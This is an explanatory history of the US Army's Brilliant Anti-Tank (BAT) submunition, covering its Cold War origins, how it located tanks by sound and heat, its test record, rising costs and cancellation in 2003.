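# The Brilliant Anti-Tank (BAT) submunition as an early autonomous weapon

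## What was the BAT submunition, and why did the US Army develop it?

The Brilliant Anti-Tank (BAT) submunition was an unpowered glide weapon that Northrop (later Northrop Grumman) developed for the US Army from 1984. A submunition is a smaller weapon that a missile, bomb or shell carries and releases near the target. A ballistic missile was to release thirteen BATs over a column of moving tanks far behind enemy lines. Each would find a vehicle by its sound and heat and dive onto it, with no further human input. The Army received a limited number from 2002 but ended the programme in 2003, and BAT never became an operational weapon.

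Official papers use several names for the BAT, including Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition and Brilliant Anti-Armor Technology. The word "brilliant" implied that it was more capable than the guided weapons of the day, which were called "smart". One BAT weighed 44 pounds (20 kilograms), according to *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history that the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

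### Tanks beyond the horizon

The Army wanted such a weapon because of how it expected a war in Europe to go. Soviet ground forces planned to attack in layers, or echelons. The first would try to break NATO's defences, and the second and third would drive through any gap, as War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* explains. DARPA planners feared that if NATO waited until the tanks came into view, one of its companies would face a Warsaw Pact battalion, outnumbered three to one or worse.

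NATO had short-range nuclear weapons for this emergency, but by the 1970s American planners had largely lost confidence in them. Van Atta and colleagues give two reasons: Soviet long-range nuclear forces had grown so much that a nuclear exchange in Europe could easily spread, and the European allies seemed unlikely to agree to fire early enough to save the front. Conventional weapons would therefore have to thin out the following echelons of tanks before they reached the fighting.

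Distance made this difficult. The Army called the mission "deep fires", and *Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition* (1997), an audit for Congress by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), puts it at ranges beyond 100 kilometres. No observer on NATO's side of the front could see that far. An aircraft with a suitable radar could, but its report started going out of date immediately because the tanks kept moving. A column moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in ten minutes. In that time someone has to pass on the report, decide to fire and launch the missile, which then has to fly to the target, so a missile aimed at the reported position would arrive after the tanks had left.

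### Why one missile should carry many weapons

The existing weapon for attacking a target whose position was only roughly known was the cluster bomb, which scatters unguided bomblets over a wide area. It worked well enough against trucks but not against tanks. *Technology Issues* (1987), a chapter in an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress of how NATO might attack the following echelons, reports that a typical pattern put one bomblet on every 20 square metres of ground, while the part of a tank's top that a bomblet could usefully hit might be as small as one square metre. At that size, the chance of stopping any given tank was roughly one in twenty. Packing the bomblets more densely would not have helped much, since most of the extra ones would have landed in the gaps between vehicles.

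The alternative was to give each submunition a seeker, which combined a sensor with the processing needed to detect a target and steer towards it. Fewer submunitions would then fall on empty ground. They could also aim for the top of the tank, where the armour was thin because Soviet designers had concentrated protection at the front. The missile no longer had to arrive in exactly the right place, because each submunition could search for its own target. A single missile carrying several submunitions could destroy several tanks, which mattered because there were so many of them.

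Engineers were working on two versions of the idea. A sensor-fuzed weapon searched a small patch of ground and fired a slug of metal at any vehicle it detected there. A terminally guided submunition, such as BAT, searched an area about fifty times larger, according to Van Atta and colleagues, and steered itself into the tank. Guided submunitions also cost much more. The Office of Technology Assessment gave representative figures of $100 for an unguided bomblet, $5,000 for a sensor-fuzed weapon and $50,000 for a guided submunition.

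Besides questioning the cost, the office warned that an enemy might fool the weapon, perhaps with just nets and fresh foliage, because a sensor would detect targets "without human intervention". It was concerned about wasted munitions and did not discuss whether a weapon should choose its own target.

### Assault Breaker

A DARPA project called Assault Breaker was the first attempt to combine these pieces. Leland Strom, a radar expert at the agency, proposed its central idea in 1975, which was to attack tanks much as air defenders attack aircraft. A radar would track both the tank column and the missile and guide the missile to the column, where self-guiding submunitions would home in on the tanks. A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, backed a version of the scheme in 1976. It noted that much of the technology existed or was nearly ready, but that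 nobody had tried to combine it.

DARPA's director, Robert Fossum, agreed in May 1978 to pay for the project despite misgivings. The system seemed "fragile" to him because it depended on a chain of capabilities, and nobody knew how well any of them would work in combat.

The best-known result came in December 1982 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. After several failures, a missile released five submunitions above five tanks, and every tank took a direct hit. The tanks were standing still and a ground radar stood in for the airborne one, so the test proved the concept only in a narrow sense, though Van Atta and colleagues treat it as proof that the concept worked. The Office of Technology Assessment found that none of the project's fourteen flights tested every function successfully. The demonstrations took place in clear weather, against targets that stood out from their surroundings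 and gave off extra heat. No flight tested an attack on a moving tank, which was the purpose of the weapon.

### Where BAT itself came from

Assault Breaker tested two submunitions, one from General Dynamics and Avco's Skeet, but not BAT. Van Atta and colleagues trace BAT's most unusual feature, its ability to detect targets by sound, to a more secret project. In the early 1970s, Northrop was working for DARPA on a stealthy "lethal" drone with acoustic sensors on its wings to detect tanks. The drone project achieved little, but Northrop kept the sensor technology and later used it in a submunition.

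DARPA gives a different account of BAT's origin. Its short web entry, *Brilliant Anti-Tank Munition*, traces the weapon to concept studies that the agency ran in the early 1970s with the Army's research centre at Fort Belvoir. The studies defined requirements for a "Terminally Guided Anti-Armor Indirect Fire Weapon System" (indirect fire is fire at targets the gunner cannot see). According to the entry, this idea developed into BAT with DARPA's support. A companion entry, DARPA's *Assault Breaker*, lists BAT among the weapons that the Assault Breaker project laid the foundation for.

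These accounts can all be partly true, since the requirement, the sensor and the plan for using the weapon may well have come from three places. But the website entries are DARPA's list of its own successes, and the one on Assault Breaker describes the resulting systems as "ultimately fielded with high success", which is wrong for BAT. The longer history was also written for DARPA, but it is based on interviews with participants and includes failures as well as successes. Its evidence suggests that BAT's acoustic sensors came from the Northrop drone and its military role from Assault Breaker.

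Sources disagree about when BAT began because they count from different events. Some count from the concept studies and the drone of the early 1970s, and others from the start of Assault Breaker in 1978. GAO counts from 1984, when the Army set up BAT as a programme of its own. BAT was a special access programme, a category of secret work with tighter restrictions than ordinary classification, which helps explain why there is little public record of its first years.

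When DARPA wrote that more than 1,100 BATs existed "a decade after the program began", it was probably counting from 1991, when BAT entered full development. Counting from 1984 would give 1994, which cannot be right because the Army had still not ordered its first production lot in 1997. The Army planned a first lot of 395, and Paul Lewis, reporting on the first production order for *Flight International*, expected a second lot of 650. The two lots total 1,045, slightly below DARPA's figure.

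### From a cruise missile to a ballistic one

On 15 May 1991, BAT won approval for full development, the stage at which a contractor turns a promising design into something a factory can make. It was then meant to be carried by the Tri-Service Standoff Attack Missile, a stealthy cruise missile that Northrop was also developing, for the Army, Navy and Air Force. "Standoff" means that the launcher stays out of reach of the defences near the target.

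The Army pulled out of that missile in December 1993. By then the missile was in serious trouble. The estimated price of each one rose from $728,000 in 1986 to just over $2 million in 1994, when the Pentagon cancelled it altogether. (Parsch (2002), in *Lockheed Martin MGM-164 ATACMS II*, puts the cancellation in early 1993, but GAO and Van Atta and colleagues agree on the later sequence.)

BAT survived because the Army had another missile that could carry it. The Army Tactical Missile System, or ATACMS, was a ground-launched ballistic missile fired from the same vehicle as the Army's existing artillery rockets. Plans for a version carrying BAT went back to 1991. ATACMS had grown out of the original anti-tank effort that began with Assault Breaker. The Army and Air Force merged their missile projects in 1983, but the Air Force left a year later and the Army continued alone. In the 1991 Gulf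 War, the Army fired 32 ATACMS missiles, loaded with unguided bomblets, at targets such as air-defence sites and supply depots. The missile had not yet carried an anti-tank weapon in war. Because ATACMS would release BAT at supersonic speed, BAT now needed a device to slow it down.

The Army designed two versions of the missile for BAT. Block II was to carry 13 submunitions about 140 kilometres. Block IIA was to carry only six, of an improved type, but as far as 300 kilometres, according to Parsch. Only Block II reached production. In a flight test in August 2000, a Block II missile flew 75 miles (120 kilometres) and released all 13 submunitions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) Block II Missile Successfully Completes Developmental Test* (2000). By then the Army had proposed, in its budget request for 2001, to cancel Block IIA and spend the money elsewhere.

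The Assault Breaker plan relied on a radar aircraft to correct the missile's course in flight as the tanks moved, but ATACMS had no such link. The official description reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *ATACMS Block II/ Brilliant Anti-armor Technology (BAT)* presents this as an advantage of BAT, which could search so wide an area that the missile did not need new targeting information after launch. The submunition's own search replaced work that the earlier design gave to a radar crew.

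Someone still had to find the column before launch, because neither the missile nor BAT carried a sensor that could do so. Project officials told GAO that they needed the column's position to be as precise as possible, which seems at odds with the claims that BAT could search a wide area. The Army considered the targeting gap serious enough to set up a committee of generals to deal with it.

### A Cold War weapon without the Cold War

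The Warsaw Pact dissolved less than two months after BAT entered full development, and the Soviet Union followed at the end of the year. The programme continued, but its stated purpose became more general. *Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS) Block II*, an annual report for fiscal year 1997 from the Pentagon's independent testing office (the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), still described the target as a column of moving armour deep in enemy territory, but it named no enemy or region. It called BAT a "precision engagement" weapon, with which American and allied forces could strike enemy formations from scattered positions.

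The developers of the improved BAT wanted it to also attack parked or cold vehicles and launchers for rockets and ballistic missiles. There was a need for this even without the threat of Soviet tank echelons, since American aircraft had flown many sorties hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991 with little success. The task was much harder, though, because the basic BAT relied on its targets moving and making noise.

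None of this reduced the planned order. The operational test office listed a planned 1,528 missiles and 19,871 submunitions. At 13 submunitions per missile, 1,528 missiles need 19,864, which is seven fewer than the office listed, and it does not explain the difference. The Army was therefore planning one full load for each Block II missile and almost no extras, so any submunitions for Block IIA would have been additional.

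GAO gives the same total, spread over fiscal years 1998 to 2006. Of these, 2,352, or about 181 missile loads, were to come from low-rate initial production, a small early run that may begin before full operational testing is complete. Northrop Grumman hoped for more customers. Lewis reported that by the time of the first production order, the company was discussing using BAT in an Air Force bomb dispenser and the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, while the Army was considering a shorter-range version on an artillery rocket. Northrop Grumman's deputy programme director spoke of building up to 20,000 by 2011.

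## How did BAT find and attack a tank by itself?

People chose which column of vehicles to attack, and each BAT selected a vehicle within it. Everything after launch ran automatically. Public descriptions mention no way for the crew to redirect or recall the submunitions once the missile was in the air.

| Step | What happens | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the column | A radar aircraft detects moving vehicles and passes on their position | People judge that the vehicles are a target |
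| Launch | A crew fires the missile towards the place where planners expect the column to be | People choose the time and the aim point |
| Loading data | The missile gives each BAT its software and mission data | Automatic, using data that people prepared |
| Release | The missile throws out 13 BATs, which slow down and unfold their wings and fins | Automatic |
| Search | Microphones pick up the vehicles, and each BAT glides to its part of the formation | The weapon |
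| Selection | An infrared seeker locks on to one vehicle | The weapon |
| Attack | BAT dives onto the vehicle and its warhead explodes | The weapon |

Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes the same division in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A human operator selects a group of targets, the missile carries the submunitions to it, and each submunition selects its own target from the group. However, BAT received the operator's choice only as a place to search. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that it could check whether the vehicles it found there were the ones people had seen.

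### Finding the column

Neither the missile nor BAT could locate the column by itself. Testing officials described this gap to GAO in 1997 as a "sensor to shooter" problem. The sensor is whatever detects the target, such as a radar aircraft, and the shooter is the crew with the missile.

The problem had already appeared in operational tests of Block IA, an ATACMS version with unguided bomblets, and had delayed the decision on that missile's full-rate production by a year. Officials expected it to affect Block II too. They told GAO that the Army had not shown it had a dedicated sensor to provide accurate targets even for Block IA.

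The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, wrote in its annual report for fiscal year 2001 that BAT had only one source of targets, a radar aircraft called JSTARS. In a test in May 2000, the Army's command-and-control system tracked large armoured columns and located them within the margin of error that BAT was supposed to tolerate. A separate demonstration of JSTARS also produced accurate and timely data, but it took place on flat ground with little radar clutter and no other vehicles, so it did not show whether operators could pick out an armoured column from other traffic. Reliability problems also put the aircraft out of action for half of the three-day demonstration.

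### From the missile to the glide

Just before release, the missile started each BAT's battery, loaded its flight software and mission data, and aligned its inertial measurement unit, which senses the weapon's accelerations and rotations. The Federation of American Scientists page does not list the mission data, but it refers to a "preprogrammed target area", so the data must at least have included that area's location.

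*Army TACMS Block II Payload Section Development*, by Lockheed Martin engineers Laughlin and Brassell (1998), describes how the supersonic missile released its thirteen delicate BATs. Ten sat in a ring around the other three, under two curved panels of missile skin. Older ATACMS versions cut their skin open with explosives, but the shock was too much for BAT. Block II instead had flattened steel tubes along the panel joints. A fast-burning cord inside the tubes made them spring back to a round shape, and in about two milliseconds they snapped the bolts holding the panels.

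Gas bags then pushed the panels into the airstream, and more bags threw out the outer ring of BATs and then the inner ring. The engineers modelled this with software that carmakers use to design airbags. In ground tests, the outer BATs left at an average of 60 feet (18 metres) per second. They left roughly 36 degrees apart to keep them from colliding.

BAT was now travelling faster than sound. A gas generator inflated a stabiliser behind it, and the oncoming air kept the stabiliser full. Lewis reported that the stabiliser slowed and steadied BAT, then dropped away once BAT was slower than sound. The tail fins and wings could unfold only after that. Because the wings carried the microphones, BAT had to slow down before it could begin its search.

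### Finding a direction from sound

BAT had four acoustic sensors designed to respond to the characteristic sound frequencies of moving armour. They were passive, meaning that they emitted no signal. Harry Quandt, Northrop Grumman's deputy programme director for BAT, told Lewis that BAT was the first acoustically guided weapon. That could be true only of weapons that home on sound through air, because, as Work points out, the US Navy's Fido torpedo was already homing on the sound of German submarines in 1943.

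A single microphone can detect a tank but cannot easily tell where it is. Two microphones can, because sound from one side reaches the nearer microphone slightly earlier. The public descriptions do not explain BAT's own signal processing, but the standard method is simple. If the source is far away compared with the gap between the microphones, then

$$\Delta t = \frac{d \cos\theta}{c}$$

where Δt is the difference in arrival time, d is the distance between the microphones, c is the speed of sound, and θ is the angle between the direction of the source and the line joining the microphones. The weapon measures Δt and solves for θ.

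BAT's wings spanned about 0.9 metres, judging by the figure that the online directory entry *Northrop Grumman BAT / GBU-44/B Viper Strike* gives for Viper Strike, a later weapon built on the same body. With microphones that far apart and sound travelling at 340 metres per second, the arrival times can differ by at most about 2.6 milliseconds. If they differ by half that, 1.3 milliseconds, the source is at about 60 degrees to the line between the microphones.

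One pair of microphones can only narrow a sound's direction to a cone, with every possible direction at the same angle to the line between them. A second pair, set crosswise to the first, leaves two possible directions, one ahead of the weapon and one behind it. Because the weapon is gliding down towards its target, the one ahead is the obvious choice.

This still gives no distance, but BAT was above its target, and a line sloping down from a known height meets the ground at one point. That may be why DOT&E listed miscalculated altitudes among the problems it found in a 2001 flight test. Wind noise could also hide the sound of the vehicles.

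Even perfect microphones could not have guided BAT all the way to a tank, because sound is slow. For example, sound from a tank 3 kilometres away takes about 9 seconds to arrive. A tank moving at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) travels about 90 metres in that time, so the sound comes from a place the tank has already left. The error shrinks as BAT gets closer, but at 300 metres it is still about 9 metres, more than the length of a tank's hull. Software could correct some of this error by assuming that the tank kept to its course. Small errors in angle add to the problem, since one degree at 3 kilometres is about 50 metres on the ground. BAT needed a direct hit, so it needed a second seeker for the final approach.

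### Sharing out the targets

Thirteen weapons searching the same column could easily choose the same tanks. Suppose 13 BATs each picked at random from 13 vehicles and never missed. On average they would hit 13 × (1 − (12/13)¹³), or about 8.4, different vehicles, and the other four or five BATs would be wasted on vehicles already hit. If every BAT went for the loudest vehicle, they would hit far fewer.

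The designers' solution was to give each BAT its own "acoustic segment" of the formation and have it select one vehicle there. An Army drawing reproduced in GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000) shows this choice as the last phase of the flight, after release and the search for the column. The public descriptions mention no radio link between the submunitions. The scheme would not need one if each BAT's segment were set in advance and all of them located the column in roughly the same place.

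Dividing the column into segments would work less well if a BAT misjudged where the column began, because it would then search part of its neighbour's segment. The separation was not perfect, since two BATs hit the same vehicle in one 2001 test.

### The final dive

Once BAT was close to its part of the column, the infrared seeker took over. It detected the heat of a vehicle, locked on and guided BAT down to a vulnerable part of the vehicle. The time sound took to reach BAT no longer mattered at this stage, because infrared radiation travels at the speed of light.

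Sources disagree about how much detail this seeker could detect. The directory entry calls it an imaging sensor, which would have recorded something of a vehicle's shape, whereas a simpler sensor might have registered little more than a warm spot. DOT&E and the Army, which are better authorities, use the word "imaging" only for the improved BAT's sensor.

The warhead was a tandem shaped charge. A shaped charge uses explosive to turn a metal lining into a thin, very fast jet that can pierce armour. "Tandem" means two charges, one behind the other. In such warheads the first usually sets off any explosive tiles protecting the tank, and the second goes through the armour beneath. According to the official description, a hit would destroy the vehicle or at least stop it from moving or from firing.

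Laughlin and Brassell report the first flight in which the whole sequence worked. A missile flew to a group of moving vehicles and released one real BAT along with dummies. The real one found, tracked and hit a vehicle. In their summary they call this a "kill", although the BAT carried a data recorder instead of a warhead. Because only one BAT had a working seeker, the flight could not test how BATs divided targets among themselves.

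### Could BAT tell a tank from a truck?

Target recognition is the least documented part of the design. The public evidence shows only that BAT searched for certain sounds and then for heat. DOT&E went further and said that BAT used its sensors to "seek, identify, and engage enemy combat vehicles". A tank's engine and tracks sound different from a car, so listening for them would have ruled out much ordinary traffic. But heavy trucks and tractors also have large diesel engines, and no public source records how often BAT mistook them for armour.

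BAT could hit the wrong kind of vehicle. In one of the 2001 tests, BATs struck two armoured personnel carriers and a truck, and the truck did not count towards the score. DOT&E does not explain whether the BAT mistook the truck for armour or was aiming at something nearby. In another test that year, every vehicle that BATs hit was standing still with its engine running fast. Engine noise and heat were apparently enough to attract it, even though the Army described it as a weapon for attacking moving armour.

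None of the public sources describes any way for BAT to tell an enemy vehicle from a friendly one. Sound and heat can at best reveal the type of vehicle, and opposing armies sometimes use the same types. The main safeguard was distance, since friendly tanks were unlikely to be 100 kilometres behind enemy lines. Distance did not protect civilian vehicles on the same roads as enemy tanks, and once the missile was in flight, their safety depended on BAT's sensors rejecting them as targets.

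The Army seems to have regarded proper target recognition as a future addition to BAT. The U.S. Army's *Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition (BAT)* (2002), a budget request to Congress, describes the missile system as "capable of near term insertion of automatic target recognition", which would limit collateral damage. Automatic target recognition usually means software that compares what a sensor detects with stored patterns of known targets. Work describes a library of such patterns for LOCAAS, an experimental weapon for hunting missile launchers, but mentions none for BAT.

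BAT must have had some rule for accepting a sound or a heat source as a target. The public record does not show what that rule was, or whether engineers wrote it by hand or derived it statistically from recordings of vehicles.

### The improved BAT

The Army began developing the improved BAT in July 1999. It kept the original's basic shape but had two new sensors, a millimetre-wave radar and an imaging infrared seeker. The radar sent out its own signal and measured the reflection, so it could detect a target that was neither noisy nor warm. Radar at these wavelengths also gets through cloud and fog that can block infrared. The Army expected the combination to work much better in bad weather and when an enemy tried to hide vehicles or confuse the sensors.

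DOT&E describes two ways the improved BAT would attack. Against moving vehicles, it would still use sound first, then follow the target with the radar and the infrared seeker. Against stationary targets, it would use only those two sensors, even for the search. This would let it attack parked vehicles and launchers, which the basic BAT was not designed to do. The warhead also had separate settings for armoured and soft targets. The official description says the setting would be chosen before impact, but not whether the weapon or the crew would choose it.

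The longer list of targets made recognition harder. A parked vehicle makes no engine noise to distinguish it from everything else on the ground. Many missile launchers are also built on large truck chassis, so a weapon meant to hit launchers but not trucks had to make a finer distinction than one looking for tanks. The Army also promoted the system's ability to overcome "large targeting errors" against launchers that fire and drive away. In such attacks, people would specify the target's position less exactly, so the weapon would have more ground to search.

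To develop the software, the contractor flew the sensors on aircraft over Grayling, Michigan, and recorded how targets appeared in the sensor data. It also built a version that locked on to a target, tracked it briefly and then opened a parachute so that engineers could reuse the hardware. The first test of this version, in May 2001, revealed problems with the recovery system and both new sensors. The Army was working on armoured targets first. As of February 2002, it planned to begin the engineering analysis for missile and rocket launchers in the following fiscal year.

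## How did BAT perform in tests, and why was it cancelled?

BAT could hit moving vehicles in good conditions. Its best test with a full load was in August 2000, when seven of the thirteen submunitions hit a target. In 2001, when the tests came closer to combat conditions, three missiles released 39 BATs, which hit only six armoured vehicles. The Army stopped those tests early, and in February 2003 it told Congress that it was ending the programme to pay for other things.

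### The first drops

In the first flight tests, an aircraft flying slower than sound, rather than a missile, dropped BATs singly or in pairs. DOT&E's 1997 annual report covered 14 of the contractor's development flights. Six had succeeded, three had failed and one did not count as a test. Officials had not yet scored the other four.

Most of the early faults were unrelated to finding tanks. On one flight the dome over the infrared seeker fogged up, so engineers added a heater. Contaminated cooling gas disabled the seekers of two BATs dropped together, and on another flight the warhead exploded too soon. On two flights, the bands that held the wings and fins against the body failed to fall away. GAO reported that redesigning them took about ten months.

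The four unscored flights were more worrying. On three, BAT never acquired a target, which was its purpose. On the fourth, someone had crossed the wires that fired the parachute.

DOT&E estimated BAT's reliability at 0.67, which matches six successes in nine scored flights. That was just below the 0.68 needed to begin low-rate production and far below the final requirement of 0.86. Each missile carried 13 submunitions, so about nine would work at a reliability of 0.67 and about eleven at 0.86. If officials had scored all four remaining flights as failures, the estimate would have dropped to 6 out of 13, or six working submunitions per missile.

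### The argument over starting production

The Army nevertheless planned to seek approval for low-rate production in December 1997. GAO objected that nobody had yet shown that the real missile could release a working BAT.

In 1991, the Pentagon required a successful release of BAT from its carrier, then a stealthy cruise missile, before production could begin. In 1994, after the switch to ATACMS, it assured GAO that production would not begin until several tests with the new missile had succeeded. But the revised production conditions of October 1995 left this requirement out, and GAO could not find out why.

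Dropping BAT from a slow aircraft was a poor substitute for a supersonic release. In May 1997, two of the devices meant to slow BAT down failed during qualification tests, the formal tests that show a component is fit for service. The redesigned inertial measurement unit was so late that none of the planned development flights would carry a qualified one. GAO concluded that the flights could not verify the design, which was their main purpose.

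It also thought the hurry was unnecessary. A BAT took 18 or 19 months to build, and the missile factory would not need the first production units until 27 months after the planned contract. The Army could therefore wait eight months without delaying the missiles. Instead, it moved so fast that it flew the next tests before finding the cause of a July 1997 test failure.

The Pentagon replied that a release from the missile was not a formal condition for production. It said two missile tests would take place before the decision anyway and that it would consider their results, although Army representatives had told GAO the opposite. It also argued that an eight-month delay would push back operational testing and raise costs. GAO answered that the Army could buy test weapons with research money, without starting a production line that would be hard to stop.

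Congress sided with GAO. According to GAO's web page for the audit, *Brilliant Antiarmor Submunition* (1997), the defence authorisation committees removed the whole $85.2 million request for buying BATs in fiscal year 1998, and the Army delayed the production decision by a year. GAO claims credit "at least in part" for these decisions.

The delay was useful because by 1998 the Army had completed the successful missile flight that Laughlin and Brassell describe, which was much closer to the testing GAO had asked for than any drop from an aircraft. The Pentagon approved low-rate production in February 1999. Lewis put the first contract at $87.8 million and expected BAT to enter service in 2001.

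### Firing the real missile

Most reports of success in the later tests come from the companies that made the weapon. Lockheed Martin, which built the missile, announced the August 2000 result on the day of the test. Northrop Grumman (2002) announced a success in April 2002, and Microwave Journal's *Lockheed Martin ATACMS Missile Performs Perfectly in Tests*, an undated article, seems to describe a later firing. The independent results are in DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) and *Annual Report FY 2002*. In the table, "countermeasures" are ways of hiding a vehicle or confusing a sensor, such as camouflage nets.

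| Test | BATs released | Targets | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2000 | 13 | 21 vehicles moving by remote control | 7 hits, 6 of them in vulnerable areas | Lockheed Martin |
| 2001, first mission | 13 | Moving vehicles with countermeasures | No hits | DOT&E |
| 2001, technical test | 13 | Vehicles with the same countermeasures | 2 armoured personnel carriers and 1 truck hit | DOT&E |
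| 2001, third mission | 13 | Three columns without countermeasures, only one of them moving | 4 vehicles hit, one of them twice | DOT&E |
| 18 April 2002 | Number not given | Moving vehicles with countermeasures | Hits on tanks, personnel carriers and howitzers; number not given | Northrop Grumman |
| 2002, two missiles | 26 | Vehicles with countermeasures | First load hit some vehicles; second load released too low to find any | DOT&E |
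| Undated | 3 live BATs, plus 10 recorders and dummies | 20 vehicles | 3 vehicles destroyed | Microwave Journal |

Lockheed Martin (2001) also reported that a test on 21 July 2001 met all its objectives and cleared the weapon for operational testing in August, but did not give the number of hits. DOT&E counted only three missile flights that year, so the July test was presumably one of them. If so, at most five of its thirteen BATs hit anything.

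The August 2000 test shows that the whole system could work. Seven of the thirteen BATs hit their targets, a respectable result against distant moving vehicles. But Lockheed Martin mentions no countermeasures, and the Army controlled the vehicles' movements on a test track.

The 2001 tests were harder. In the first mission, the testers shifted the missile's aim point to imitate the errors that crews would make in war. Wind noise hampered the acoustic sensors, and the seekers also did badly against the countermeasures. The third mission had no countermeasures, but the air was turbulent. All the hits fell on one of the two stationary columns, and none on the moving column between them.

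Over the three flights, 39 BATs scored eight hits, including one on the truck and two on the same vehicle, so they hit six armoured vehicles. A year earlier, GAO had put the price of a loaded missile at about $2.6 million in 1991 dollars, which makes the cost roughly $1.3 million for each armoured vehicle hit. Three flights are a small sample. DOT&E described turbulence as a likely cause of most of the problems in the third mission, and a commander might have chosen a calmer day. But an enemy would also choose when to move, and DOT&E's next report called those conditions realistic.

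Malfunctions do not explain most of the misses. DOT&E judged that 31 of the 37 production-standard BATs, or 84 per cent, had functioned as designed. The requirement was by then 91 per cent, so the shortfall meant about eleven working BATs per missile instead of twelve. There were only eight hits, so at least 23 BATs worked properly but hit nothing.

BAT performed poorly at finding targets when there was wind or the enemy tried to hide. The other parts of the system did better. The missile was accurate and released every production-standard BAT. The warhead also passed, after seven test shots at a Soviet-designed T-72 tank and seven explosions on target in flight tests.

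Because of this poor performance, the Army stopped the operational test after two of its five planned missions. (The technical test was not one of the five.) The Army also cancelled the decision on full-rate production of the basic BAT.

Northrop Grumman described the April 2002 test much more favorably. Emmitt Gibson, its vice president for precision munitions, called the flight "highly successful", and the company thought BAT had exceeded the Army's requirements, though it acknowledged that official scoring was not yet available. The flight may have been one of the two in a two-missile firing that DOT&E describes for the same year, but neither source confirms this. The Army expected to fire missiles in pairs in war. In the two-missile firing, a software fault in the launcher made the second missile release its BATs too low, and all thirteen were wasted.

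After the 2002 firing, DOT&E concluded that the basic BAT was "not operationally effective against targets with realistic countermeasures" and that high wind also hurt its performance. This assessment deserves more weight than the companies' announcements because the office had no weapon to sell and reported failures as well as hits. The *Microwave Journal* article reports that three live BATs destroyed three vehicles. That is a good result, but the article mentions neither countermeasures nor wind, so it does little to weaken DOT&E's assessment.

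### A dearer weapon for fewer tanks

While the tests went badly, the price kept rising. GAO found in 1997 that the cost of development had grown from $700 million to $1.2 billion since 1992, in 1991 dollars, with $270 million of the increase going to the improved BAT. Production then followed the same path:

| In 1991 dollars | June 1995 | December 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| BATs planned | 19,902 | 15,707 |
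| Missiles planned | 1,806 | 1,206 |
| Price of one BAT | $66,000 | $119,000 |
| Price of one missile without BATs | $599,000 | $1,032,000 |
| Price of one loaded missile | $1.5 million | $2.6 million |
| Total cost of production | $2.2 billion | $3.1 billion |

According to GAO's December 2000 report, the Army was going to pay about 40 per cent more for a third fewer missiles. Programme officials blamed poor early estimates, technical problems and a production run that had stretched from nine years to fourteen.

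GAO also doubted that the Army still needed the weapon. American planners now expected less than a fifth as many armoured targets as in the Cold War, and the services already owned 35 types of weapon for attacking them. The Pentagon defended BAT with a study of a hypothetical war in 2007. In one version the Army fought with its existing weapons, and in the other with everything it planned to buy, including many more BATs. The Army achieved its objectives in both, but faster and with fewer casualties in the second. GAO pointed out that the study did not show how much of the improvement came from BAT, or whether the other services' weapons could have achieved the same.

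The Army's plans had also changed. In October 1999 its chief of staff announced a move to lighter forces that could deploy more quickly, a programme known as Transformation. The House Appropriations Committee expected it to cost at least $70 billion over 12 to 15 years. The missile that carried BAT had traditionally belonged with the heavy armoured divisions, and GAO could not tell what role it would have in the new force.

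### The decision to stop

Even after the 2001 tests, the Army hoped to switch production to the improved BAT. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002) requested $190.3 million in research and development money for fiscal year 2003, nearly all of it for the improved version, with further spending planned until 2007. Ervin's *Pondering Tactical Missile Payload* reported that the Army was meanwhile reviewing its whole missile programme, including Block II, which testers had rated poorly.

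Congress then cut $145.3 million, about three-quarters of the request. The U.S. Army's 2003 edition of the same budget paper lists the cut but not Congress's reason. It also announces that Block II and the improved BAT would end after fiscal year 2003 "in order to fund Transformation and other higher priority Army programs".

This explanation is probably true but incomplete. Transformation needed money, and BAT was an expensive weapon from the older, heavier Army. But the Army had many expensive weapons, and BAT had just failed its operational test. The budget paper mentions neither the test results nor any unease about a weapon that chose its own targets.

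Accounts date the cancellation differently because they refer to different stages. The Army had halted operational testing of the basic BAT by February 2002, but according to Parsch, it still planned that August to have the missile ready for use in early 2003. Congress's cut applied to the fiscal year that began in October 2002. The improved BAT received no money in that year's revised budget, so its development had in effect lost its funding before the Army announced the cancellation in February 2003. The fiscal year ended on 30 September 2003, which is probably why some accounts say "late 2003".

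According to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR) Summary Tables* (2003), the estimated cost of the whole programme, including development and inflation, fell from $6.5 billion to $2.4 billion "because the program was terminated".

### How many were built

The best estimate is about 1,200 production BATs. Northrop Grumman gave that figure for its contract in April 2002. It fits DARPA's count of more than 1,100 and DOT&E's statement that the Army would accept about 90 loaded missiles, which would hold about 1,170 BATs. The Department of Defense lists a final quantity of 1,462, but this seems to combine missiles and submunitions, and may include those used in development.

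The Army approved some of these missiles for "conditional release", which let units have them to meet an operational need even though the weapon had not passed its tests. DOT&E wrote that the first batch would go to forces in Korea, with storage in the United States. BAT therefore came closer to service than its cancellation suggests, although the public record does not confirm that the missiles reached Korea.

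### Viper Strike

In 2002 the Army dropped a BAT from a Hunter reconnaissance drone, and the following February's budget paper described an "urgent need" for a laser-guided version for the war on terrorism. That version, which reused BAT's airframe, became Viper Strike.

Viper Strike had a semi-active laser seeker, which steers towards laser light reflected from a target. The seeker sends out no beam of its own, so someone has to mark the target with a laser first. According to the 2004 edition of the U.S. Army's budget paper, the Army demonstrated Viper Strike against targets marked by Hunter drones and by portable laser designators, and planned to add satellite navigation.

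Besides tanks and missile launchers, Viper Strike's list of targets included pickup trucks, cars, machine-gun crews and light buildings. Many of these would have been hard for BAT to pick out by sound and heat, but a person picked out targets for Viper Strike. The Army promoted the weapon for attacks that needed great precision and little damage to the surroundings.

Some of the improved BAT's technology also survived for a while. The Army spent $55.9 million in fiscal year 2003 on Viper Strike and a separate seeker that, like the improved BAT's, combined radar and infrared.

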